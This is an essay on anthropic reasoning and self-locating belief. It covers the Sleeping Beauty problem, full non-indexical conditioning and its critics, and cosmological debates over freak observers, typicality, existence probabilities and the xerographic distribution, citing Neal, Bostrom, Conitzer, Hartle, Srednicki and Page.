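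David Lewis argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. That is her probability on Sunday, and she already knows then that she will wake at least once, so waking seems to teach her nothing relevant to the coin. Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that this answer also fits the Reflection Principle, which holds that someone who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow should already have that credence today. If Beauty expects her credence in heads to be 1/3 on Monday, she has no obvious justification for a credence of 1/2 on Sunday.

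In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Wolfgang Schwarz reaches 1/2 in another way. If the coin lands tails, any change Beauty makes to her beliefs between Sunday and Monday also fixes her beliefs on Tuesday. Her Sunday state then has two successors, as if she had split in two, and every account of such splitting that Schwarz knows of gives 1/2. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025), he treats the loss of information as central to the problem. After tails, Beauty cannot keep what she learned on Monday, so she cannot meet the ideal norms for changing beliefs over time, and the question is which norm she should follow instead. Neal, by contrast, thinks the memory loss is a distraction. He compares the two awakenings to the sailor's two children, who face the same question without forgetting anything.

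Beauty's probability for heads depends largely on whether she has learned that she is awake at least once or that she is awake now. The first is certain whichever way the coin lands, so it leaves heads at 1/2. For the second, we can give each of the four combinations of coin and day a probability of 1/4. Being awake now rules out heads on Tuesday, so the other three combinations get 1/3 each, and heads gets 1/3 because only one of them includes it. Terence Horgan defends 1/3 by having Beauty update on being awake now. Pust (2013), in *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge*, replies that a probability must be a degree of belief that the believer could rationally hold in some possible situation. Beauty can't wonder whether she is awake now without being awake, so her probability of being awake now is always 1 and she has nothing to update on. Sober made a similar claim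 about the prisoner in front of the firing squad.

FNC avoids this argument, because it uses a third statement: that on some day during the experiment, Beauty has exactly the experiences she is having. No two awakenings are the same in every detail. A fly on the wall might crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate and blood sugar will differ enough to affect her thoughts at least slightly. Suppose that her exact experience has a probability of ε on any day she is awake, independently of the other day. If the coin landed heads, it had one chance to occur. If the coin landed tails, it had two, so the probability that it occurred at least once is 2ε − ε². Bayes' rule gives

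P(heads | this experience occurs) = ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1 / (3 − ε)

For any realistic ε, this is 1/3 to many decimal places. If the experimenters could make the two awakenings exactly alike, the experience would have the same probability after heads as after tails, and the answer would be 1/2. Lewis's argument is therefore correct for the evidence he considers, but on Neal's view, Lewis leaves out the details that make this awakening different from the other one.

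### Bets, Mondays and a second coin

Several arguments that don't depend on the fly also favour 1/3, though some are stronger than others. Suppose Beauty is offered a bet each time she wakes up, which wins her 2 dollars on tails and loses her 3 on heads. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents per bet and refuses. If she gives it 1/3, she expects to gain 33 cents per bet and accepts. Accepting is the better policy because she makes the bet twice after tails, so she gains an average of 50 cents per experiment. She can work this out on Sunday, and would then want her later self to accept.

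But a halfer can accept the bet too. If Beauty realises that she will make the same choice at every awakening, she can work out the value of that choice for the whole experiment while keeping the probability of heads at 1/2. The value is 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 3, again a gain of 50 cents. FNC's answer is usually slightly above 1/3, so *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* defends it against both sides. The paper argues that the betting arguments for exactly 1/3 and exactly 1/2 both use the wrong effective payoffs, and that with the right payoffs Beauty bets correctly using FNC's probability. The bets therefore don't seem to settle which probability is right.

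Halfers have a harder time explaining what happens when somebody tells Beauty that it is Monday. If she gave heads 1/2 and divided the other 1/2 equally between tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday, ruling out Tuesday leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails. Rescaling gives heads a probability of 2/3. Yet the experimenters need not toss the coin until Monday night, so she would be giving 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Lewis accepted this result. Neal calls it ridiculous, because Beauty then knows nothing relevant that distinguishes her from anyone else predicting a coin toss after a good night's sleep. Elga started from the premise that heads should have a probability of 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. If Monday and Tuesday are also equally likely after tails, then all three awakenings are equally likely and heads has a probability of 1/3.

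Some halfers avoid 2/3 by ignoring the day. Conitzer calls their policy the Halfer Rule. It sets the probability of every world that conflicts with the evidence to zero and rescales the rest without counting the positions in them. This amounts to updating on existential evidence with a short description. Conitzer's counterexample has two fair coins. The researchers wake Beauty on both days, with the usual memory loss, and show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart. She sees heads and has to judge the probability that the two coins landed the same way.

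Her credence that the coins match should be 1/2, because the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether another matches it. But if she sees heads, the Halfer Rule eliminates only the world with two tails. Each of the other three worlds gets 1/3, and the coins match in just one of them. If she sees tails, her credence is also 1/3, so she knows on Sunday that it will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever she sees. If someone then tells her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2. She can predict this change too, although she neither sleeps nor forgets anything before it happens.

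FNC gives 1/2 throughout. Beauty's detailed experience includes seeing heads, so it has two chances to occur if both coins landed heads, one chance in each of the two worlds where the coins differ, and none if both landed tails. The world with two heads therefore gets half the probability. Conitzer notes that the usual thirder method of counting awakenings gives the same answer.

Halfers can also get 1/2 here if Beauty treats her current awakening as a random draw from those that actually occur. She is then certain to see heads if both coins landed heads, and has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads if only one did. But if the researchers leave her asleep whenever the day's coin shows tails, a heads awakening is certain in all three worlds with at least one heads, and her credence that the coins match falls to 1/3. Her credence therefore depends on what the researchers would have done on a tails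 day, even though she can see that today's coin landed heads. FNC gives 1/2 in both versions.

### Beauty and the Prince

Neal's own test adds a companion who has the same information and an easier problem. A Prince sleeps in the same room as Beauty. The researchers wake him on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands, and make him forget Monday in between. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, what probability should he give to heads?

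The Prince could have found her asleep. He has a 1/2 chance of finding her awake after heads, since he doesn't know the day, and is certain to find her awake after tails. Ordinary conditioning therefore gives him a probability of 1/3 for heads. He can explain this to Beauty, who will agree that his reasoning is right for him. Neal sees no reason for her to give a different answer, because they know the same facts. The conversation doesn't seem to matter either, since she could predict what he would say if he were behind a curtain. Neal then asks whether removing the Prince altogether would really make a difference.

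Under SSA without SIA, if each uses only his or her own awakenings as the reference class, Beauty says 1/2 for heads and the Prince says 1/3. If the class includes both people's awakenings, Beauty has one of the three after heads and two of the four after tails, so both say 2/5. Their answers approach 1/3 as the class grows to include everyone else's awakenings. To keep 1/2, a halfer must use a narrow class and accept that Beauty and the Prince cannot resolve their disagreement by discussing it.

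Some halfers do accept it. Conitzer reports that John Pittard defends a version of halfing on which two participants in an experiment with the same information can rationally have different credences. Conitzer points out that a third party could then make a sure profit by betting with each of them. Halfers might also say that Beauty and the Prince have different evidence because only the Prince could have found Beauty asleep. The mother and her child in the Sailor's Child differed in the same way. But by the time Beauty and the Prince talk, both know the setup and know that she is awake.

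In *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, Caie independently defends the premise that people with shared information should be able to agree. He argues that there must be some rational way to update that guarantees agreement about what the world is like between people who have told one another everything they know. This is easy to prove if all their beliefs are third-person. Pooling their information leaves them with the same evidence, so if they started with the same prior, they end up with the same credences.

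But Caie argues that once people's beliefs include ones about who or when they are, his principle conflicts with both of the standard answers to Sleeping Beauty. A thirder can avoid the conflict by adding conditions on what counts as complete pooling, though Caie thinks these conditions implausibly limit the evidence people can share by talking. This is a problem for anyone who uses the companion argument to support 1/3 in general. FNC may fare better than other ways of reaching 1/3, because it updates only on third-person evidence, which Beauty and the Prince can share in full. It would still lack fine details to condition on in idealised versions of the problem, where every awakening is exactly alike.

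### Third-person equivalents

FNC omits the fact that the memories are mine, but Perry and Lewis seemed to show that such facts can't be left out. The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that, given what a person believes, each of that person's first-person beliefs is equivalent to some third-person belief, which would support FNC against this worry.

Suppose Beauty wonders whether today is Monday. She believes that a fly is crawling up her wall while she thinks this exact sequence of thoughts, and that this combination occurs only once in the history of the world. Given these beliefs, "today is Monday" is true if and only if "the awakening with that fly and those thoughts is on a Monday" is true. The second sentence can be part of a hypothesis about the world. Whenever Beauty has a description that she believes fits only her present situation, she can use it to translate anything she learns about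 "now" into a statement about what the world contains.

Moss's claim is compatible with Perry's supermarket example, in which no description could replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. The claim concerns what is equivalent given a person's other beliefs, and those can include the belief that he is the one a description fits. It has trouble with Lewis's two gods if neither can tell that some description fits him and not the other. It also fails for the three robots in the room if nothing in their programs or memories distinguishes them. But people are rarely in this position, since even those who spend two hours in the same waiting room come away with different memories.

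"The fly crawls up today" and "the fly crawls up on one of the days" are equivalent for Beauty only once she has seen the fly crawl up. Before that, they differ, because after tails the second could come true on the other day. Bayes' rule uses the probabilities the evidence had beforehand, and for a rare detail after tails, the first statement has a probability of ε and the second nearly 2ε. Moss's claim therefore shows that Beauty can express what she knows in third-person terms, but FNC still needs examples like the coin flips and the Prince to establish that the third-person statement has the right likelihood.

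### Does the fly matter?

The fly is still an odd thing to base an answer on. Whether it crawls up or down is unrelated to the coin, and either way Beauty's credence in heads falls to about 1/3. If the awakenings had no distinguishing details at all, FNC would leave her credence at 1/2.

Neal would reply that if including a piece of information changes the answer, the information was relevant. The coin determines how many chances the whole experience has to occur, and that number matters even though the fly's direction doesn't. He also objects to using perfectly identical awakenings as the standard case. Memory erasure is only mildly fantastic, but making two days feel exactly the same may be impossible in principle, and he suspects that assuming it without saying so leads people astray.

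A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's post *Anthropics* has a better objection. The reader argues that FNC gives the right probability for someone who committed in advance to answer only on seeing one particular sequence, but Beauty made no such commitment. Suppose that instead of the fly, she sees a screen with three random digits, each 0 or 1, and it shows 111. This sequence appears at least once with probability 1/8 after heads and 15/64 after tails, so FNC gives heads a probability of 8/23, or about 0.35. If we repeated the experiment many times and kept only the runs in which 111 appeared, heads would make up 8/23 of them. But Beauty would have answered whatever the screen showed, and if we keep every run, heads makes up half.

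An old riddle has the same structure. A man has two sons, and we ask him whether at least one was born on a Tuesday. If he says yes, the probability that both were born on the same day of the week is 1/13. If we instead meet one of the sons at random and he tells us he was born on a Tuesday, the probability is 1/7, as it was before we met him. The critic thinks Beauty's evidence is like meeting a son at random. If so, 111 has a probability of 1/8 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

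However, treating her awakening as a random one from those in the experiment means applying SSA with Beauty's own awakenings as the reference class. This reasoning makes her disagree with the Prince. The objection shows that FNC depends on a choice about how the evidence reached her, but the critic's answer also depends on such a choice. We could also count awakenings rather than runs. Exactly a third of the awakenings with 111 on the screen follow heads, and FNC's answer approaches a third as the sequence gets longer, because the sequence becomes very unlikely to appear twice in one run.

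### Predictable shifts

Armstrong objects in *Anthropics* that FNC makes people change their minds in ways they can predict. Suppose the world contains either one or two copies of you, with equal probability. The copies start out identical and never communicate. Each then sees a random bit, 0 or 1. Before anyone sees a bit, someone with your memories exists in either case, so FNC leaves the probability of two copies at 1/2.

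Now you see a 1. If there is one copy, the probability that someone sees a 1 is 1/2. If there are two, it is 1 − 1/4, or 3/4. The probability of two copies becomes

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5

If you had seen a 0, the answer would also be 3/5. You could have predicted this before the bit appeared, so it is hard to see why your credence was still 1/2. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell raised the same difficulty for existential evidence, using an example of people flipping coins. FNC was supposed to improve on existential evidence by including every detail, but your credence still shifts predictably as the details accumulate.

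| Random bits seen and remembered | Someone sees this sequence, one copy | Someone sees this sequence, two copies | Probability of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 0.636 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 15/64 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | about 2/1024 | 0.667 |

The probability of two copies approaches 2/3, the value SIA would have given from the start. Armstrong adds that if every copy then forgets all but its last bit, the probability falls back to 3/5, although nobody has gained evidence against a second copy.

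Ordinary conditioning can't produce such shifts, because it requires the possible pieces of evidence to exclude one another. The average of the later credences, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is, then equals the earlier credence. But "someone sees a 0" and "someone sees a 1" can both be true if there are two copies. Each has a probability of 5/8, so their probabilities add up to more than 1. An outsider who received a full report would learn that the copies saw only 0s, only 1s, or both. The first two reports would lower the outsider's probability of two copies to 1/3, and the third would raise it to 1. The reports have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, so the weighted average is 1/2, the same as the earlier credence. A copy who sees a 1 never learns whether another copy saw a 0, so it can't tell whether the full report would be "only 1s" or "both".

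Armstrong's case differs from Sleeping Beauty, where thirders also move predictably from 1/2 to 1/3, although one reader replied to him that the two were the same. Thirders can defend their move. Conitzer points out that Beauty does not always wake up on Tuesday, and that if she could notice in her sleep that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of heads. If that day is included, her credence in heads is 1/3 in three of the four combinations of coin and day and 1 in the other, which averages 1/2. Armstrong's copies cannot use this defence, because they are awake the whole time and nothing duplicates them or erases their memories between the two credences.

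The best defense of FNC is that real people are never near the top of the table. By the time someone can ask how many copies of her exist, she remembers so many independent details that one more random bit changes her answer by far less than she could notice. This makes the inconsistency harmless in most practical cases but does not remove it. Two robots that start from the same program with empty memories would be in the first row. Under FNC, they would begin at 1/2 while knowing that within a few bits they would be close to 2/3. SIA avoids the shift by counting both robots from the beginning, before they have memories to tell them apart.

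## Universes large enough to contain every observation

FNC relies on describing an observer in so much detail that a second match is very unlikely. But how unlikely a second match is also depends on how many observers there are. In a large enough universe, someone fits even the longest description, so "someone observed this" has a probability near 1 whatever else is true, and it can't favour one hypothesis over another.

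### Two temperatures for the background radiation

Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, argues that we may well live in a universe large enough to contain every possible human observation. On the standard Big Bang theory, space is infinite if it is flat or negatively curved and has the simplest overall shape. It would then contain infinitely many planets and black holes. Black holes evaporate by emitting particles at random, and there is a minute chance that the particles from any given black hole form a human brain in a particular state, such as seeming to remember a reading on a dial. Molecules in a gas cloud could fall into the same arrangement. Bostrom calls the results freak observers. With infinitely many chances, every possible human observation occurs somewhere with probability 1.

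Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1 kelvin, and both theories describe a universe large enough to contain every observation. If the rival theory is true, almost everyone who measures the temperature properly gets 3.1, but rare freak observers seem to remember getting 2.7. Let E be the statement that someone observed 2.7 kelvin. Both theories make E almost certain, so by Bayes' rule, updating on E leaves their probabilities essentially unchanged, and the measurement would give no reason to prefer 2.7 kelvin to 3.1.

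The same argument applies to theories about anything, so it would make every other experiment useless as well. It would even undermine the astronomical evidence that the universe is infinite. Bostrom finds this absurd and concludes that E misstates the evidence. The problem is worse than a scientist's ability to protect any theory from unwelcome data by changing some other assumption, because in that case the data can still make the theory less probable, and here they could not. It also differs from ordinary scepticism, because a sceptic points out that I could be a brain in a vat, while in a universe of this kind deceived brains really exist, in every state a human brain can be in.

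Bostrom argues that counting only accurate observations would not exclude the freak observers, because the processes that produce their brains also produce small environments for them to observe. Somewhere in the 3.1 kelvin universe, a working instrument correctly records 2.7 because a chance fluctuation has changed the local temperature. Clusters of galaxies may be too large to form in this way, so accurate observations of them could still count as evidence, but experiments on anything of ordinary size would not.

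Bostrom's own solution is to replace E with "we observed 2.7 kelvin". Ordinary observers outnumber freak observers by trillions to one, so if the temperature is really 3.1, only a tiny fraction of observers observe 2.7. He adopts the Self-Sampling Assumption to turn that fraction into a probability that we would observe 2.7.

### How many observers it takes

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* offers a reply that still treats the evidence as "someone observed this". Neal thinks the black holes are a distraction, because equipment failure, noise, incompetence and fraud produce misleading observations much more often. He puts the chance that a scientific observation is wrong at no less than one in a billion, and thinks the observable universe quite likely has more than a billion inhabited planets. "Someone measured 2.7 kelvin" may therefore be nearly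 useless as evidence even if the universe is finite. But full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) conditions on someone having both measured 2.7 kelvin and had all the reasoner's other memories.

Let m be the expected number of observers who match me in everything except the reading, and suppose it is the same on both theories. All but one in a billion of these observers read the right temperature, and the rest read the other theory's temperature. If m is the sum of a great many candidates' tiny chances of being such an observer, the probability that at least one observer matches me and reads 2.7 is about 1 − e^(−m) on the 2.7 kelvin theory and about 1 − e^(−m/10⁹) on the 3.1 kelvin theory.

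| Expected matches apart from the reading (m) | Someone matches and reads 2.7, if 2.7 is true | Someone matches and reads 2.7, if 3.1 is true | Factor in favour of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 10⁻⁹ | 630,000,000 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 10¹² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So a few duplicates don't weaken the measurement as evidence. It stops being useful evidence only when there are enough near-duplicates that, on average, about one of them would make the mistake.

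Neal estimates how large the universe would have to be to contain even one duplicate. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If each neuron and its connections store a single bit, which is probably far too few, there are 2 to the power of 10¹¹ possible sets of memories, or roughly 10 to the power of 30.1 billion. Differences in genes add a factor of only about 10 to the power of 180,000. To count observers, Neal assumes that each of 10¹¹ galaxies has 10¹¹ stars, and that every star has a planet with 10¹⁰ inhabitants in each of 10¹⁰ generations. That makes 10⁴² observers in the observable universe. Dividing by 10⁴² subtracts only 42 from the exponent, so the whole universe would need to be larger than the part we can see by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30.1 billion.

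The estimate treats every set of memories as equally likely, although real memories follow patterns. But it could be far too high and the conclusion would still hold. If only one neuron in a thousand stored an independent bit, there would still be about 10 to the power of 30 million possible sets of memories. Some string theorists think that their theory allows 10⁵⁰⁰ or more different sets of physical laws, each realised in some universe. Even when Neal imagines 10⁶⁰⁰ universes with up to 10³⁵⁰ galaxies in each, he counts at most 10¹⁰⁰⁰ observers, far too few to make a duplicate likely.

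### What changes if the universe is infinite

No finite estimate helps if the universe is infinite. Many cosmologists believe that the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of extremely rapid expansion, and most theories of inflation imply an infinite universe. Such a universe would contain infinitely many observers with exactly my memories, and infinitely many others who differ from me only in having read 3.1 kelvin. Neal accepts that FNC then no longer solves the problem of freak observers. He recommends ignoring infinity for now, as everyone does in daily life.

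Neal gives some reasons for thinking this harmless. Light from most of an infinite universe has not had time to reach us, so our knowledge remains finite. If an immortal observer kept receiving information from ever more distant regions, her memory would have to grow, which would make her duplicates rarer and more distant. It is hard to see how she could notice them. He also suspects that our reasoning about infinite universes relies on premises that would be false in one. For example, if every outcome happens somewhere, it is unclear why anyone should try to bring about a good outcome here.

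This may be sensible practical advice, but it doesn't explain why ordinary evidence would still count in an infinite universe. As the universe grows, FNC's factor falls towards 1, as the table shows, and stays there. Someone who keeps using a factor of a billion is following a different rule. One such rule compares the expected numbers of matches, m and m/10⁹, which gives a factor of a billion in every row.

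In an infinite universe, though, both expected numbers are infinite and have no definite ratio. We can count the observers in a finite part of the universe and let that part grow, but according to *Perspectives in cosmology* (2009), the result depends sensitively on how we do this. Suppose there are infinitely many red regions and infinitely many blue ones. If we count them in the order red, blue, red, blue, half are red. If we count two reds for every blue, two thirds are red, and we still never run out of either colour. The problem of finding a principled way to count is called the measure problem.

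### At least one instance of our data

Cosmologists also use existential evidence, usually without mentioning Neal's rule. Hartle and Hertog's *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) distinguishes third-person probabilities, about what the universe contains, from first-person probabilities, about what we observe. A physical theory provides only third-person probabilities. To derive first-person probabilities from them, Hartle and Hertog treat us as a physical system with certain data, D, and condition on the universe containing at least one instance of D.

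We can divide the universe into N regions, each about as large as the part we can observe. If each region has probability p of containing D, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as with the candidates in FNC.

If p is 0.001, a universe of 10 regions contains D with a probability of about 0.01, and a universe of 1,000,000 regions is practically certain to contain it. The larger universe has 100,000 times as many regions but is only about 100 times as likely to contain D. If p is 10⁻⁹, the probabilities are 10⁻⁸ and about 0.001, a ratio of almost exactly 100,000. So the probability is roughly proportional to the number of regions only when even the larger universe is unlikely to contain D.

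Suppose a theory allows just two histories. With probability 1%, the universe has 1,000,000 regions, all red. With probability 99%, it has 10 regions, all blue. D covers everything we know except the colour of our own region.

| Chance that a region contains D | At least one D in 10 blue regions | At least one D in 1,000,000 red regions | Probability that we see red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.999 |
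| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the first row, we should expect to see red, although a red universe is unlikely to occur. Hartle and Hertog think this follows from the theory and from our being physical systems, with no further principle about observers. They also point out that we don't need to calculate p if D is rare in both histories or common in both, because p then cancels out. Nobody can calculate p, since it depends on billions of years of evolutionary accidents.

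They apply the method to inflation. James Hartle and Stephen Hawking proposed a quantum state for the universe, the no-boundary state, which gives the highest third-person probability to histories with very little inflation. Our observations require about 60 e-folds, and the universe grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every direction during each one. That multiplies its volume by about 10⁷⁸, so there are many more places in which we could exist. If we are rare in every history, weighting the histories by volume makes a long period of inflation much more likely from our point of view. In some models, inflation never stops in some parts of the universe, which physicists call eternal inflation. D is then common in the histories with eternal inflation and rare in the rest, so the histories with eternal inflation get nearly all the first-person probability.

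Hartle, Hawking and Hertog (2010), in *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation*, find that whether D is rare or common could affect what we measure. Small variations in the background radiation should follow a bell curve if D is common in all the likely histories. If D is rare, variations that make the universe larger get extra weight, which slightly distorts the curve. On their assumptions, the shape of the curve is therefore evidence about the size of the universe far beyond what we can see.

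They also check whether it matters which instance of D is ours. Suppose that a universe contains n instances and that we are equally likely to be any of them. Each has a probability of 1/n, so the probabilities add up to 1 and n drops out. This gives the same formula as conditioning on at least one instance. But the result depends on everyone in a given history seeing the same thing. If some instances of D are in red regions and others in blue ones, the theory does not determine what we should expect to see.

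### Are we typical?

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, consider a model universe that goes through a series of cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. Each cycle has the same probability of containing an observer. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in the other only some are. Our evidence is that we see red, which they interpret as "there is at least one red cycle with an observer in it".

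Suppose there are 1,000,000 cycles, each with a probability of 0.001 of containing an observer, and the some-red theory makes 10,000 of the cycles red. On that theory, about 1,000 observers exist and about 10 of them see red. The probability that at least one sees red is still 0.99995, so seeing red hardly counts against the theory. In an infinite universe, someone is certain to see red on both theories, so the observation doesn't count against the some-red theory at all.

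Bostrom would consider this a refutation, but Hartle and Srednicki accept it. They think that rejecting the some-red theory because most of its observers see blue commits the "selection fallacy" of reasoning as if some physical process had picked us at random from all observers, when we have evidence that we exist but not that anything selected us.

Hartle and Srednicki's main example compares two theories about life on Jupiter. In one, jovians, intelligent beings living in the planet's atmosphere, far outnumber humans. In the other, there are no jovians. Nobody would reject the first theory just because it makes humans unusual, yet someone who treats herself as a random member of the H humans and J jovians multiplies its likelihood by H/(H + J). Hartle and Srednicki note that even if this factor were right for one human author, a second human author would not square it, because a human's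 coauthor is very unlikely to be a jovian. They allow a scientist to give theories that make us typical a higher prior, provided she says openly that this is a preference and not something the data show.

The example is a good argument against counting jovians, but it doesn't show that we should ignore blue-seeing observers who are otherwise like us. A jovian differs from us in many ways that we knew about before considering either theory. An observer in a blue cycle could have all our data except the colour, and before we looked, we couldn't have ruled out being that observer.

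*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) objects that we assume we are typical whenever we interpret an experiment. Suppose a result has a one-in-a-million chance if a theory is true. We would normally reject the theory if we got that result. But if a million laboratories elsewhere are running the same experiment, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets the result even though the theory is true. On Hartle and Srednicki's approach, we could still refute the theory by repeating the experiment often enough. But the number of repetitions we need depends on how many laboratories the universe contains, which we don't know, so we could never tell when to stop.

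*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes their claim that no observations support our typicality. It argues that we can establish in a few minutes that we are typical humans, and uses a thought experiment about colonies on other planets to extend the conclusion to observers elsewhere. The check on humans seems sound, but the extension is much weaker because we have no data on observers elsewhere and it relies on an analogy instead.

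### Existence probabilities that add up to 2

The physicist Don Page objects in *Typicality Defended* (2007) that every theory must assign probabilities to all the observations we might make, and that these must add up to 1. He imagines a universe with 1,000 regions, where an observer in one region is certain to see data D₁ and observers in the other 999 are certain to see D₂.

| | D₁ | D₂ | Sum |
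|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that someone has these data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability that we have these data, if all regions count equally | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 |

The existence probabilities add up to 2 because D₁ and D₂ can both exist. But we can't observe both, so they are mutually exclusive as results of our own observation. In an ordinary laboratory experiment, only one result occurs, so the two ways of calculating agree.

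The probabilities can sum to 2 without contradiction because "someone has D₁" and "someone has D₂" are separate statements about the world, and both can be true. Hartle and Srednicki never treat them as alternatives. The same was true of the random bits that Armstrong's copies saw. But the sum shows that existence probabilities cannot serve as ordinary likelihoods, which require a theory that gives more probability to one result to give less to the others. A theory on which every result occurs somewhere gives each result an existence probability of 1.

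Page illustrates this point with an extreme case, the theory that everything exists. The theory is very simple, so it might deserve a high prior. If all that counts is whether an observation exists, the theory also predicts our data with certainty, and physicists could stop looking for a better one. Page compares using existence probabilities to "putting the theory on steroids". If the theory must instead divide a total probability of 1 equally among infinitely many observations, ours gets a probability of zero. Neal describes a similar trick that works against FNC in finite universes. If a theory is disfavored because it predicts too few observers, its supporters can add a trillion unconnected universes to supply the missing observers.

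The opposite extreme is a theory on which our data are the only data anyone has. Page gives such a theory a low prior, because it would have to specify our data in full and so would be very complicated. The low prior counts against the theory even though it gives our data a probability of 1, which his requirement might seem to reward. He compares it to solipsism, which is less simple than the theory that other people exist, though it better predicts one's own experiences.

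Page agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that nothing selected us, and he uses random selection only as a way of calculating. Physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics similarly believe that every outcome occurs but calculate as if nature chose one. The comparison shows that Page's method is not obviously a mistake, but it doesn't tell us how to weight the observers. Quantum mechanics supplies the weights of the branches, and nothing comparable supplies the equal weights in his second row. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* also moves towards Page's view, since its rule takes into account that the reasoner's evidence could have been different.

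### Testing a theory together with an assumption about us

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, conceded that theories of a very large universe cannot be distinguished by the mere fact that some observer sees the data D. They still held that no physical theory, however complete, specifies which instance of D is ours. They therefore add a separate assumption, the xerographic distribution ξ, which gives the probability that we are the observer at each possible location. Observations then test the theory and ξ together, and the pair has a joint prior, just as a theory alone would.

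The choice of ξ affects what we learn from seeing red. If we are equally likely to be any of the observers who see red, we are certain to see red if such observers exist, so the likelihoods are the same as for existential evidence. If we are equally likely to be any observer of either colour, the likelihood of seeing red is the fraction of red cycles multiplied by the probability that any observers exist. Under this second assumption, seeing red favours the all-red theory by about 100 to 1 if only 1% of cycles are red on the some-red theory. The same calculation works in an infinite universe if the fraction of red cycles is well defined. A solution to the measure problem would define such fractions, but it would not establish that we should treat ourselves as typical.

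Treating the assumptions as rival hypotheses has an awkward result. Suppose that, on the some-red theory, an infinite universe contains observers of both kinds and 1% of its cycles are red. Suppose also that each of the four pairs starts with a credence of 1/4.

| Theory | We are equally likely to be | Likelihood of seeing red | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red | any observer | 1 | 0.332 |
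| All red | any observer who sees red | 1 | 0.332 |
| Some red | any observer | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Some red | any observer who sees red | 1 | 0.332 |

Our credence in the all-red theory rises from 1/2 to only about 2/3. It would not rise further if one cycle in a trillion were red, because the some-red theory still fits our data in the last row. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) shows more generally that, for any fixed theory, the assumption that fits the data best is that we are typical of the observers who have those data. It fits best because it already includes those data in its description of who we are.

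Srednicki and Hartle can answer this by testing pairs on new data, which they consider the most important test in any case. Suppose that before measuring the background radiation, we assume that we are typical of everyone who shares our data so far. If the 3.1 kelvin theory is true, nearly all of these observers will read 3.1. If we read 2.7, the pair of theory and assumption has failed, even though someone somewhere was bound to read 2.7. In their own example, a laboratory measures a constant of nature many times and uses the average so far to predict the next measurement. The method works only if the assumption stays fixed while the new data come in, because every theory passes again if we later redefine the group to include only those who got our result.

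They also allow us to assume that we are not typical. If most instances of D belong to brains produced by chance fluctuations, we may assume that we are not among them, because a theory in which we are fluctuations cannot predict what we will see next. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a prior instead.

Some of the later disagreement is about which parts of the problem belong to physics. Born's rule, which turns a quantum state into probabilities, requires a mathematical operator for each possible result. Page's *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe* (2010) argues that the rule fails when observers have exact copies, because an observer who doesn't know where she is doesn't know which operator to use. *Rescuing the Born Rule for Quantum Cosmology* (2010) replies that the rule gives the probabilities Page wants if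 one allows a more general kind of measurement. Srednicki and Hartle keep Born's rule for third-person probabilities and use ξ for the rest. Their diagnosis is better, because an observer with copies would face the same problem in a universe governed by classical physics. A more general measurement may give the right probabilities, but someone still has to choose the one that weights the copies correctly.

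*Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) criticises the joint test for treating ξ like an unknown fact, such as a coin's bias, which tosses give evidence about. ξ is already a set of probabilities, so a prior over versions of ξ consists of probabilities of probabilities. If I learn that my cell is blue, I should be certain that I am not in a red one. But if I only change my confidence in different versions of ξ, I may keep some confidence in a version that still gives me a chance of being in a red cell. The paper recommends updating ξ itself in the usual way, by ruling out the red cells. This handles the information correctly, but it needs a starting version of ξ, which requires deciding which observers I might have been before I saw the colour.

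## Treating oneself as a sample of observers

To choose Srednicki and Hartle's distribution ξ, I have to decide which observers I might have been. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), I choose a reference class and give every actual member of it the same chance of being me. My evidence is then that I am one of the observers who observed this, not just that such observers exist.

### Two ways of counting

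Suppose that a world contains c observers in my reference class and that d of them have exactly my data. Under SSA, the likelihood of my data in that world is d/c. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) also multiplies the world's prior probability by c, on the grounds that I was more likely to exist if more observers did. The weight of each world, before rescaling, is therefore

SSA alone: prior × d/c

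SSA with SIA: prior × c × d/c = prior × d

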